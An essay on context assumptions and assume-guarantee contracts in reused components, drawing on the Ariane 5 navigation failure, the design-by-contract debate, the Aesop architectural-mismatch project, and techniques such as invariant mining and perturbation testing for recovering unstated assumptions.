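# Context assumptions and assume-guarantee contracts when understood components are recombined

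## What a component takes for granted about its surroundings

A context assumption is a condition that a component's surroundings must meet for some claim about the component to be true. An assume-guarantee contract records that condition alongside the claim that depends on it. Engineers use both ideas because they often build new systems from existing parts, and a part that worked in one system can fail in the next even though nobody changed it.

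A component here is a part of a system with its own inputs and outputs, such as a program module, a device, a trained model or an AI agent. Its context is everything outside it that can affect whether it works, including inputs, other components, hardware, users and the weather. A guarantee is what the component is supposed to do whenever its assumptions about its context hold. Composition means connecting components so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others. The integrator is the person or firm that connects the components and is responsible for the result.

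### A distance sensor and a braking controller

Suppose a vehicle has a sensor that measures the distance to whatever is ahead. The sensor's makers have tested it and claim that it is accurate to within 0.5 m if visibility is at least 50 m and the vehicle's speed is at most 20 m/s (72 km/h). A braking controller uses the measured distance to decide when to brake. Its makers claim that it stops the vehicle in time if the distance it receives is wrong by at most 1 m and the brakes deliver a deceleration of at least 6 m/s².

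The controller can tolerate an error of 1 m and the sensor's error is at most half that, so the sensor's guarantee makes one of the controller's assumptions true, which engineers call discharging the assumption. Neither component can discharge the assumptions about visibility, speed and the state of the brakes, so the integrator has to justify them. If the vehicle is a city delivery van with a speed limiter and well-kept brakes, and the firm keeps it in the depot on foggy days, the integrator has good grounds for believing that all three hold. The pair then works, and the people who run the van can fairly say that they understand it.

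Now the integrator fits the same sensor and controller, unchanged, to a car that travels on a motorway at 35 m/s (126 km/h). This makes the sensor's assumption about speed false. The sensor may still be accurate to within 0.5 m at that speed, but its contract no longer guarantees it. Without that guarantee, the integrator has no basis for the controller's assumption about distance error, so the claim that the car stops in time is unsupported too, even though the controller's own assumptions don't include speed.

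"In time" presupposes that the obstacle comes into range early enough, but nobody wrote down how early. A vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 33 m to stop from 20 m/s and about 102 m from 35 m/s, since stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. In the van, the omission does little harm because 50 m of visibility exceeds the stopping distance. On the motorway, 50 m is less than half the stopping distance, so the move exposes this unrecorded assumption as well as breaking a recorded one.

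### What "understood" usually means

The claim that a part is understood therefore usually depends on an unstated condition. People don't state it because it was always true in the system where they studied the part. Recombination can make the condition false without changing the part, so inspecting the part again may not reveal the problem.

A column on software and safety in Communications of the ACM gives the example of someone who fires a gun in a large deserted area, pointing it away from themselves, and then does the same in a crowded mall. The gun is just as reliable in the mall, but firing it there is not safe. The author concludes that showing each component to be safe in isolation does not show that the whole will be safe. The column also gives real cases, including navigation software that was harmless in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to the loss of an Ariane 5.

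What we learn about a component before it is used can carry over to new systems if we state the conditions under which it holds. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, who work on automatic software checking, argue that a component has to satisfy its properties only in specific environments, so a check against every possible environment can be overly pessimistic. For example, no distance sensor is accurate in every fog at every speed, but a sensor is still useful if the claim about its accuracy specifies the fog and speeds it covers.

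The columnist's objection still has some force. The columnist reports having seen hundreds of software-related accidents, all caused by faulty requirements rather than by faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe ones. On this view, formal verification can show only that two formal models agree. If an integrator specifies the wrong requirement or omits a condition, matching contracts will not correct the mistake. Checking the contracts is still useful for establishing whether the written claims are consistent, but it does not show that the system is safe.

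Unwritten conditions also cause problems between manufacturers and their suppliers. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018), a long survey of the field, identifies incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use as a recurrent cause of failure there. For instance, nobody has passed on how other parts can fail or which shared resources may cause interference. Designers also make hidden assumptions about things like computing resources, which no one can then compare with the resources actually available. Market figures from 2008, reprinted in the survey, show 63% of integration, test and verification tasks in the car industry running late, against about 30% of architecture and specification tasks. The figures are old and do not single out hidden assumptions as the cause, but they are consistent with that explanation, since a mismatch between two suppliers'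 assumptions often stays invisible until someone connects the parts.

### From program proofs to contracts

The practice of writing down such conditions grew out of attempts to prove programs correct. In 1969 Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, building on work by Robert Floyd, introduced the notation P{Q}R. It means that if the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes. Hoare left open whether Q finishes, partly because that can depend on the size and speed of the computer. Under the notation's rule of composition, if the first part of a program establishes exactly what the second part requires, running the two in sequence produces the second part's result, provided that the first part's precondition holds. The argument about the sensor and the controller has a similar structure.

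Hoare also showed that a program can depend on an unstated property of the machine it runs on. Suppose a computer's only whole numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a program adds 3 + 1. On one design the operation never completes, on another it returns 3, the largest number available, and on a third it wraps round to 0. A proof that assumes one of these behaviours does not apply to a computer with another. Hoare observed that many large programs in supposedly machine-independent languages rely on some peculiarity of one machine, and that their programmers don't notice until someone moves the program to another. His remedy was to try to prove the program correct from premises that hold on every machine. Where the attempt fails, it reveals the hidden dependence, and the programmer can either rewrite the program or list the peculiarity among its preconditions.

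Preconditions are enough for a program that runs alone, because nothing else changes the values it stores. When programs run at the same time and share memory, one can change values that another is using. Jones (1981), in *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*, extended the proof rules to cover this. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, set out the two conditions that give rely-guarantee reasoning its name. A rely-condition states what the developer may assume about interference from other programs, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference that the developer's own program may cause. Earlier methods proved each finished program correct separately, then checked whether the proofs interfered with one another. Jones objected that a bad assumption could then come to light after people had built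 on it. The new method did not yet handle deadlock, where programs wait for each other forever, but it had developers state their assumptions at the start. For processes that share no memory and only exchange messages, Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, likewise specified each process by a pair of assertions. This line of work is known as assume-guarantee reasoning.

Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, popularized the word "contract". He explained the idea in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) with the example of a Paris courier. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 m, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes nothing, but if it meets the listed conditions, the courier may not add new ones. Meyer calls this the No Hidden Clauses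 rule. A software contract likewise determines who is at fault, since a broken precondition means a bug in the calling program and a broken postcondition means a bug in the routine it called. By that standard, the integrator is at fault for the motorway failure, not the sensor's makers.

As the one exception, Meyer counts general laws and common business practices as part of every contract even when nobody restates them. This is harmless between two Paris firms, but a condition that everyone on a project finds too obvious to write down is the kind most likely to be lost when the component moves to people who don't share their background. The later work that Benveniste and colleagues survey extends contracts from software to whole systems with physical parts, where much more can be left unstated, including timing, energy use and the failure rates of other equipment.

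### Contracts and explanations

A contract specifies the conditions a component requires of its surroundings and the behaviour it guarantees when they hold. An explanation describes how the component works. People who talk about understanding a component often mean having an explanation, but an integrator often needs the contract.

Suppose the distance sensor sends out pulses of light and times their return. Visibility then matters because fog scatters light. This explanation isn't enough to derive the 50 m figure, which also depends on pulse strength, receiver sensitivity and how much error the makers will accept. The contract contains the figure but no reason for it. That is enough for an integrator who only wants to know whether the van's routes qualify, but an engineer who must decide whether the sensor could also work at 35 m/s needs the explanation or new tests.

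In the 1970s, the computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers should usually be given a module's contract but not an explanation of how it works inside. Parnas wrote in *Software Engineering or Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs* that the connections between modules "are the assumptions which the modules make about each other". The calls and data formats in the usual diagrams are only a small part of these assumptions. Proving the whole system correct takes two lists for each module: the properties it should guarantee and the properties it requires of the others. Programmers who know too little about other modules can't write efficient code. But if they can see inside a module, they may come to depend on a detail that its author regards as incidental. That creates a new assumption, which the next change to the module may break.

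Parnas tested this with a class of undergraduates in 1971. Twenty students each wrote one module of a small indexing program, working independently and without knowing which combinations would be tested. Five of the modules failed to meet their specifications. The other fifteen could be combined into 192 versions of the program. Graduate students who knew nothing of the modules' internal behaviour assembled and tested 25 of these, and all 25 ran. So recombination can succeed with written interfaces alone, without any explanation of the parts, at least for a small program with carefully chosen boundaries. Parnas reported that when the group turned to operating systems, the specifications grew unwieldy, and hiding some differences between computers inside one module reduced efficiency.

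The same piece of work can also produce both a contract and an explanation. Hoare expected a correctness proof to help explain "not only what is happening but why", and such a proof also includes its premises. If the argument depends on how the machine treats 3 + 1, a reader can find that assumption at the line that uses it and copy it into the preconditions.

This combination is hard to get with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. An example is a neural network that estimates distance from camera images. No programmer chose the network's rules, so there is nobody to ask what they assume, and it may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems* (Okumus, Ramic and Kugele, 2025) examined 288 papers from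 a search in July 2023 and found two that proposed contracts for learned components. The count is more than three years old, but it suggests that this research started late. The study also notes that industry has not widely adopted contract-based design even for ordinary software.

Researchers have produced many explanations of neural networks, which identify internal parts of a trained model and describe how those parts carry out a task. The central question is whether such explanations can supply the missing assumptions about context, as a proof does for a program. To be useful to an integrator, an explanation would have to identify what the network's behaviour depends on in its context, precisely enough for someone to check it in the next system. An account of the mechanism could be entirely correct for the inputs the researchers studied and still not provide this, just as knowing that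 a sensor works by light doesn't tell an integrator how much fog it can tolerate.

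## Ariane 5: a sound component in the wrong rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off its flight path about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded near the launch site at Kourou. Press reports put the loss at half a billion dollars. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts it at 1.9 billion French francs, about $370 million, and a year's delay to the programme. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent board of nine, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions of the French Academy of Sciences. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996), points to a navigation unit that was practically the same, especially in its software, as one then flying without trouble on Ariane 4.

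### How the flight failed

The unit, called the inertial reference system (SRI, after its French name), measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Its own computer turns readings from laser gyroscopes and accelerometers into angles and velocities, which the rocket's main computer uses to swivel the nozzles of the main engine and the two solid boosters. Ariane 5 carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran as a backup so the main computer could switch to it at once if the active unit failed.

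Before launch, an SRI must determine which way is down and which way is north by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation. This calculation, called alignment, is valid only while the launcher stands at a known, fixed position, and its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 5, the alignment software kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. The unit entered flight mode 3 seconds before ignition, so the software ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

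The alignment software stayed on because, more than ten years before, engineers had wanted to be able to stop the countdown of earlier Arianes in its last few seconds and restart it without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Leaving the software on for 50 seconds gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the rocket would share software with Ariane 4. The Inquiry Board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

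The alignment software calculated the horizontal bias, BH, which indicates how precise the alignment is over time and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. In the backup unit, 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine and about 30 seconds after lift-off, BH was too large to convert. This raised an exception, which signals that an operation has failed. The specification required the unit to respond to every exception by reporting the failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor.

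About 0.05 seconds later the active unit failed in the same way. (Le Lann puts the gap at 72 milliseconds, but that is the length of the data cycle in which the backup stopped.) The main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active SRI was now sending a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer then drove the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air loads separated the boosters from the main stage, and the separation triggered the self-destruct system. This sequence ended about 39 seconds after the ignition command, before the alignment software was due to stop at 47 seconds.

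This sequence is well supported. Search teams recovered both SRIs from the debris, and investigators read out their memories. Simulations that ran the SRI software against the actual flight path produced the same chain of events.

The overflow need not have destroyed the rocket. The Inquiry Board judged that the decision to shut the processor down was fatal, because a unit cannot re-establish its orientation in mid-flight. Shutdown is a reasonable response to a random hardware fault, since the faulty unit stops and the working one takes over. But two units with the same software and nearly the same inputs will usually share a design error, so this backup gives no protection against one. The backup scheme therefore relied on the context assumption that the two units would not fail together. Le Lann identifies another assumption, that a failed unit would simply stop. The SRIs instead sent error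 messages, and nobody had made sure that the main computer could distinguish these from flight data.

### How the assumption got lost

Engineers had considered this kind of overflow when they designed the software for Ariane 4. They wanted to keep the SRI computer's workload below 80% of its capacity, and protecting a conversion against overflow takes processor time. So they checked every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they judged that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this.

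The conclusion was true on Ariane 4, where BH stays below the limit with an adequate margin during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and follows a different path, so its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. The Board does not publish values of BH, but if BH grows in proportion to horizontal velocity, a flight that reached only a fifth of the limit on Ariane 4 would correspond to one that reached the limit at the same point in the flight on Ariane 5.

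It is less clear whether the original reasoning was sound. *Ariane 5* (Nuseibeh 1997), a short essay on the competing diagnoses, holds that the decision not to protect BH was correct when the engineers made it and became wrong when the requirements changed. The Inquiry Board was harsher, finding no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the three unprotected variables. It also concluded that nobody had fully understood what values BH could take once the alignment software was running in flight. The engineers seem to have been right about Ariane 4 without having shown why. This made the later mistake easier. If they had derived the margin from the Ariane 4 trajectory, the trajectory would have been among their premises, as the machine's arithmetic is in the proofs Hoare proposed, and anyone moving the unit to a new rocket would have had a reason to recheck it.

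The source code contained no justification for leaving BH unprotected. The documentation was so large that the assumption, though agreed, was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners then agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification. The supplier therefore had no stated limit on BH to alert it to the problem and no Ariane 5 flight path from which to calculate BH.

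The supplier tested the SRI rigorously for environmental conditions, even beyond what Ariane 5 would demand, but never ran it through the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. The specification did not include the trajectory, so nobody had asked for such a test. A test bench cannot reproduce a launcher's accelerations, but engineers can feed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable rotates it. The Board was confident that this would have exposed the failure.

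The other opportunity came when the firm responsible for the whole launcher ran a large number of simulated flights. Much of the real equipment took part, but software models stood in for the two SRIs. The original plan had been to include the real units and feed them artificial signals. In 1992 the project dropped this, for several reasons:

- The units already counted as fully qualified at equipment level.
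- The test electronics could not generate signals precise enough for the navigation software.
- Engineers can simulate failures only with a model, not with real equipment.
- The SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection between them.

The Inquiry Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong, because a system test should check the whole system for its particular use. The Board saw a definite risk in treating the unit as validated by its own tests or by its earlier service on Ariane 4. A software model can reproduce a limit in the real unit only if its writers know about that limit. The simulations could confirm that the rest of the rocket worked with an SRI that behaved as expected.

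The Board proposed something close to a contract. The SRI's specification did not list the operational restrictions that resulted from how the unit was built. The Board wrote that such a "declaration of limitation" should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that it would have revealed that the unit did not comply with the Ariane 5 trajectory. In recommendation R4, it therefore asked for a qualification review of every item of equipment that contains software, with all restrictions on the item's use made explicit to the reviewers. In R10, it asked for trajectory data to be included in specifications and test requirements. Either recommendation would be of limited use alone, because reviewers need both the restrictions and the facts about the new rocket to check them against. ESA took up both in its statement of 23 July, *Ariane 501* (1996), promising a more systematic flow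 of information upwards, about how each item behaves normally and in failure, and downwards, about how the launcher uses it in flight.

### Would a contract have saved the flight?

Six months after the Board reported, Meyer and the computer scientist Jean-Marc Jézéquel used the accident to argue for design by contract in *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997), a two-page column in the magazine *Computer*. They reject the idea that management, the programming language, the design, the implementation or the testing was to blame. They find it unacceptable that engineers reused a module with no precise specification. In Eiffel, the conversion routine would have opened with a precondition that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum. They warn that conclusions after the fact are risky, but answer "probably yes" to whether this precondition would have prevented the crash.

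They give three reasons. Programmers can switch on automatic checking of preconditions during tests, which might have caught the error. The checks can also stay on in flight, although the limit on processor load made that unlikely here. Their main argument is that in a project with so much quality control, any competent team would have reviewed the code to check that every call satisfied every precondition, and would have seen immediately that Ariane 5 did not meet those of the Ariane 4 routine.

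Jézéquel and Meyer's account differs from the official one on some technical points, one of which affects the argument. They write that nothing caught the exception, so it crashed the software and the on-board computers. According to the Board, the SRI detected the exception and responded exactly as its specification required, and the main computer went on running with bad data. A violated precondition in Eiffel also raises an exception. With the checks left on in flight and the same specification, the SRIs would still have shut down and the rocket would still have been lost. Someone would have needed to specify a better response, such as having the unit continue to send its best estimate, as the Board later recommended.

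The fullest reply came from Ken Garlington, a developer of flight-control software at Lockheed Martin whose projects included the F-16 and F-22 fighters. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, does not dispute that contracts can be useful. He disputes "probably". For the review to have worked, Garlington argues, five things would all have had to go right:

- The programmers would have had to write the precondition, and write it correctly.
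- The review team would have needed the expertise to recognize the problem.
- The team would have had to read the code and not some other document.
- It would have had to single out this precondition from all the others.
- It would have needed the information about Ariane 5 that showed the precondition to be false.

The programmers probably would not have written the precondition, because they considered the overflow practically impossible. Garlington also uses the column's own sample to show how easy it is to get such a condition wrong. In the version that Jézéquel and Meyer put on the web, the routine receives an integer. The real error occurred while the software was converting a floating-point number to an integer, so it would have happened before the precondition was checked. The version printed in *Computer* has the correct type, so this criticism does not apply to it. But neither version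 sets a lower bound, so a value below −32,768 would satisfy the precondition and still overflow. The right maximum is not obvious either, since it is 32,767 only if the routine does not rescale the number.

Reviewers would have needed expertise beyond the SRI to find the fault, because the SRI was internally consistent. The fault appeared only when the unit operated within Ariane 5, and a different company was responsible for Ariane 5 as a whole. BH is also a calculated quantity, so a reviewer would have had to trace the calculation back to the flight path to find its range, and do similar work for many other preconditions.

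Garlington's best point seems to be that reviewers lacked information. The partners had deliberately left the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI's specification, so a reviewer at the supplier could have had a perfect precondition but nothing to compare it with. The omission also undermines the argument from testing, because in tests with Ariane 4 flight data, BH would have stayed within its limit and never triggered the check. Garlington concedes that a reviewer from the company in charge of the launcher might have had access to the trajectory, but that company had taken part in the decision to leave it out and might not have questioned it.

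Garlington also denies that contracts were necessary. He argues that a full system test with the real SRIs would very probably have found the fault without any change to the code. The failure occurred during normal operation on a normal flight path, testers would not have had to simulate an earlier malfunction, and they could not have missed the complete shutdown it caused. The Board's findings support him, though more cautiously, since it said that including the SRIs in the test could have detected the failure.

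Jézéquel (1997), in *Re: Rebuttal to Ariane paper*, answered that reviewers would not have had to read the code, because Eiffel's tools extract the contract from it and the engineers would have reviewed that contract before considering reuse. He added that the disputed article was a short magazine column, not a technical paper. In an earlier comment he had gone further and granted that, strictly speaking, design by contract is not necessary, and is not sufficient without a proper engineering process around it. Garlington (1997), in *Rebuttal to Ariane paper*, took this as agreement with his criticism of the column.

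The reply addresses the objection about reading code, since a systems engineer who doesn't program could read a short extracted contract, but it doesn't address the missing trajectory. By then the two men disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. In Jézéquel's summary, everyone agreed that Ariane 5 was a striking case of assumptions that were once true and later became false. They disagreed about whether Eiffel-style assertions would have been a useful and practicable way to express those assumptions.

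Three years later, in the online discussion *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, Meyer (2000) made a narrower claim. He argued that people who work with contracts check them routinely, and that this habit "would most likely have caught the problem" by inspection alone. He did not think that using Eiffel would by itself have avoided the bug. Checking contracts was already standard practice among people who used them, so it was not a remedy chosen with hindsight.

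David Gillon objected in the same discussion that the Ariane engineers had installed a whole piece of equipment, rather than calling a library routine, and had assumed that its Ariane 4 requirements still applied. An organization with a good procedure for re-examining contracts may still decide that it doesn't need to use it in a particular case. Meyer replied that under his method nobody reuses anything, including equipment built in some other way, without first asking what its conditions of use are. The answer may be wrong, he said, but asking would probably have been enough in this case. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how organizations behave under time and cost pressure, and neither Meyer nor Jézéquel offered evidence from a comparable project. Garlington had already complained that the original column contained no such data.

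Ladkin (1998), a specialist in accident analysis, reviewed the dispute and found Jézéquel and Meyer's argument fundamentally mistaken and Garlington's critique broadly correct. He considered the accident a requirements error, for which a better way of writing modules was not the most obvious cure. But his own conclusion was closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's than to Garlington's. He thought it good practice to document the range of values a module can accept. He also argued that a language that forced programmers to declare "no handler" for an unprotected conversion would have brought the gap to safety examiners' attention, though they might still have skimmed over it.

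The original column's central complaint holds up. Nobody had attached the restriction on the SRI's use to the unit in a form that would stay with it. The Inquiry Board independently reached the same view and, without mentioning Eiffel, asked for the restriction to be included in the unit's specification. The column's "probably yes" is harder to defend, because it depends on reviewers who had both the restriction and the trajectory, and the project's own decisions had made such reviewers unlikely.

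Garlington's remark that BH is a calculated value also affects how the restriction should be written. A precondition that BH must fit into 16 bits is exact, but it refers to an internal variable of an alignment routine, and the people who plan a launcher's flight have no reason to know that variable exists. Le Lann argues that the range of BH follows from physics that software engineers do not control, and that the flight would still have failed if the conversion had taken place in hardware. (He also writes that BH determines the commands to the nozzles, but in the Board's account it is only an internal indicator, and the nozzles moved because of the diagnostic data.) For the launcher's designers to check the condition, someone who understood the alignment calculation would have had to restate it as a limit on horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds of flight. The designers could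 then have compared that limit with the planned trajectory of Ariane 5.

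## Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

The engineers behind the Ariane navigation unit had at least discussed the assumption that later failed. In the early 1990s the Aesop project at Carnegie Mellon University ran into assumptions that no document mentioned. Aesop was a program for generating design tools. Given a description of a style of software architecture, it was meant to produce an environment for designing systems in that style. Little of the underlying machinery was new, so the team planned to take most of it from existing software. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995), in *Architectural Mismatch*, describe the four packages they chose:

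- OBST, a public-domain database, to store the designs.
- InterViews, a Stanford toolkit for building graphical interfaces.
- SoftBench, a Hewlett-Packard product that lets one tool announce an event to others.
- MIG, a Carnegie Mellon generator of the code that one program needs to call procedures in another.

Other developers had already used all four packages in several projects. The packages were written in C or C++, their source code was available, and they ran on the team's machines. The team expected to combine them in six months with one person-year of work. It took two years and nearly five person-years, and the resulting system was huge, slow and hard to maintain. At first, saving a diagram of about 20 objects took several minutes.

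Each package had seemed to work in the team's initial tests, but problems appeared when the packages had to work together. The team traced nearly all of these problems to conflicting assumptions about the system each package would belong to, and called such conflicts architectural mismatch.

### Four kinds of assumption

Some of the assumptions were about the components themselves, including which of them controls the order of the work. SoftBench, InterViews and MIG each had an event loop, which is code that waits for an event, calls the routine that handles it and waits again. The three loops were incompatible, so to make the user interface respond to SoftBench's events, the team had to reverse-engineer the InterViews loop and make it check for those events. They ran out of time to adapt MIG's loop.

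Developers also make assumptions about the connectors, the channels through which components interact. SoftBench's developers expected tools to communicate mostly about files, so SoftBench sends everything as text strings. MIG's code passes C data structures. Aesop's tools mostly handled pointers to objects in the database or in C++ programs, so the team had to write translation routines even though all the software was in C and C++. Translating on every database call became the worst performance bottleneck.

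The global structure of a system is the pattern of which parts communicate with each other. OBST suited a star-shaped system, with a database in the middle and independent tools around it. Two tools using the same data at once would conflict there, and OBST prevents this by blocking transactions tool by tool. Aesop's tools were supposed to cooperate by handing parts of a job to one another. Under OBST's rules they could have deadlocked, each holding a lock that the other needed, so the team had to build a second transaction mechanism on top of OBST's.

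The last group of assumptions concerned the construction process, meaning the order in which developers generate, compile and combine the code. The makers of several packages expected the rest of the program to be ordinary code that their package would tie together. MIG, for example, needs a flat list of C procedures. With more than one such package, the team had to make the code that each one generated look like ordinary code to the others. After some changes, they had to run OBST's preprocessor, describe the resulting procedures in MIG's notation, run MIG to produce a new database server and then rebuild every tool.

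This is the builders' own account of one project, and they worked out the four categories afterwards. They consider whether they were just poor system builders, and reject the idea mainly because they suspect others have had similar trouble. The categories are still useful as a checklist, because most of these conflicts would not show up in a list of permitted input values. Garlan and colleagues note that good documentation may state a routine's preconditions, but there was no comparable convention for recording, say, which component runs the event loop.

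"Architectural Mismatch: Why Reuse Is So Hard" proposed four remedies. Developers should document the architectural assumptions a component makes about the infrastructure below it, the software that uses it and its peers. They should build large packages from parts that others can replace separately. The field should develop standard ways of bridging mismatches, such as wrappers that give an old component a new interface. It should also collect guidance on which components work well together, something designers at the time learned by trial and error.

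Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom returned to the subject 14 years later in *Architectural Mismatch* (2009). By then developers were reusing thousands of lines of code for every line they wrote. The clearest progress was in prevention. Shared frameworks, web browsers, virtual machines and the common build conventions of open-source communities had removed many mismatches in advance. Documentation had improved much less. Standard notations existed, but few people used them, and the common ones generally did not let tools detect mismatches. Wrapping an old stand-alone application as a service often meant rewriting almost all of it. New difficulties had also appeared, such as components that had to deal with untrustworthy software over the internet and systems that changed their parts while running.

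A shared framework prevents mismatch by getting everyone to make the same assumptions, but it doesn't necessarily record them. An integrator who takes a component out of its framework may therefore know as little about its assumptions as the Aesop team did, and has to recover them another way.

### Reading code and interfaces

Reading code works best for finding assumptions that leave a trace in it, and software can do some of this reading more reliably than people. *Verifying Determinism in Sequential Programs* describes a Java checker that warns when a program's result could differ from one run to the next. In 90,097 lines of code it found 87 previously unknown errors, some in programs whose developers had been very concerned about nondeterminism. But such a checker looks only for the kind of assumption its designers had in mind. The field in which Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer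 work has more general algorithms, which derive the weakest assumption under which a component works, but they need a formal model of the component.

A function's code often doesn't show what its callers are supposed to guarantee. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. One of its functions stores a character in a block of memory and moves to the next position without checking that space is left. Most language models given only this function report a possible overflow. Calling the function twice with room for one character does cause an overflow, but the cURL developers rejected the report because the caller is supposed to check for space first.

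Liu and colleagues asked a language model to construct such a failing program for each of 12 bug reports that the cURL developers had rejected. It succeeded for four, but only by using surroundings that the developers ruled out. The researchers then added a missing condition to each of those prompts, and the model could no longer produce a failure. Three of the conditions were that the caller has checked for space, that only one thread uses the data and that time values are not negative. The fourth was a rule about stored cookies. None of these context assumptions was visible in the function's own code.

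An integrator can use the same approach by working out which surroundings would break a component, then asking its developers why those surroundings never occur. This only works if somebody still knows the answer. It is also likely to miss conditions that nothing in the code reflects, such as the visibility the distance sensor needed, and conditions so familiar that neither the integrator nor the developers think to question them.

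### Inferring preconditions from recorded runs

Specification mining tries to recover a component's specification from its behaviour. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) introduced the classic tool, Daikon, which looks for likely invariants. An invariant is a condition that always holds at a given point in a program. Daikon adds code that records the values of variables at places such as the start and end of each procedure, and the user then runs the program on a set of tests. Daikon checks the recorded values against a fixed list of patterns, such as a variable being constant, lying within a range, or being a linear function of another, and drops each pattern at its first counterexample. It reports the patterns that survive enough checks, and those that hold at the start of a procedure are candidate preconditions.

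Ernst and colleagues tested Daikon on a textbook program that adds up the N numbers in an array B. They ran the program on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements, with values between −100 and 100. Daikon reported that N equals the length of B, which is crucial to the program's correctness but was missing from the textbook's formal specification. It also reported that N is between 7 and 13 and that no element is below −100. These two conditions describe the test data, and they disappeared when the researchers used arrays with more varied lengths and values.

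The first set of runs can't be used to distinguish the useful condition from the accidental ones, because all of them held in every run. Even the useful condition is stricter than necessary, since the same code can add up just the first part of a longer array. The integrator wants to know where the component stops working, which successful runs alone don't show.

More recent measurements suggest that accidental conditions are common. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026), two reviewers judged 50 of Daikon's invariants from six large Java projects without knowing which tool had produced them, and a third person settled disagreements. They judged that 38 of the 50 (76%) held in the recorded runs but not in general. Mining also misses conditions that matter. In *SemLoc* (2026), a study of locating faults, Daikon inferred an average of 78 invariants per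 program from passing tests, but in 451 of 809 faulty programs no failing test violated any of them. This is only indirect evidence about context, since the faults were in the programs themselves.

Daikon can report a variable that never changed in the old context as a constant, but its constancy might be a requirement or a coincidence. If nobody recorded the variable, as is likely for the operating system or room temperature, it won't appear in Daikon's output. Mining data from Ariane 4 flights would have given the range of horizontal bias on those flights, but not the limit at which the conversion failed.

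The accidental conditions are still useful because, as Ernst and colleagues note, they can indicate the context in which people have used a function. An integrator could read "N is between 7 and 13" as the range of cases for which there is evidence, and treat an array of 5,000 elements as a reason for new tests. This would raise many false alarms, but it would also show when a recorded variable moves outside its old range.

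### Changing the context on purpose

The direct way to find out whether a component needs a condition is to change the condition and see whether the component still works. Some programming languages now do this automatically for the order in which a hash table, a common data structure, lists its contents. That order usually isn't guaranteed, but in practice it is often the same every time, so programmers come to depend on it without noticing. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, an essay named after the observation that users will eventually depend on anything a system observably does, recommends randomizing the order. Go has done so since its first version in 2012, and Python turned on a similar randomization by default the same year. A program that depends on a particular order is then likely to fail while its author is still working on it.

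Testers can also vary the whole environment. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) describes rerunning unchanged tests under different operating systems, browsers and versions of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Some tests failed only because one of these had changed.

The tester has to choose what to vary and by how much, and a choice that works in one place may not work in another. A tool called Shaker puts heavy loads on the processor, memory and storage while tests run, so that hidden assumptions about timing cause failures more often. It had been effective for Java and Android, and *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reports a trial of the same settings in Python. For the same number of test runs, Shaker did not find significantly more unreliable tests than simply repeating the tests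 did. This result is consistent with Python needing its own settings, a possibility the paper raised at the outset.

Perturbation also depends on tests that can detect a failure, so a component that returns a plausible wrong answer will pass. It cannot reveal an assumption that nobody thought to challenge. If the Aesop team had tested each package under other operating systems and heavier loads, they would probably still have missed the clash of event loops, because it appears only when a package is combined with another that has its own loop.

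### Asking a language model

A language model has learned from code written for many different contexts, so it might suggest conditions that never varied in the component's own history. Arvan and colleagues tested this with a tool named Oca. A model reads each Java method and a description of its class, then proposes conditions. The project's tests then eliminate any conditions they disprove. Of the 50 surviving conditions that reviewers judged, 9 (18%) did not hold in general, compared with 76% for Daikon. In a separate test on 25 real bugs, Oca's conditions exposed 9 and Daikon's 4. The samples are small, but Oca used gpt-4.1-mini, a modest model by the standards of late 2026.

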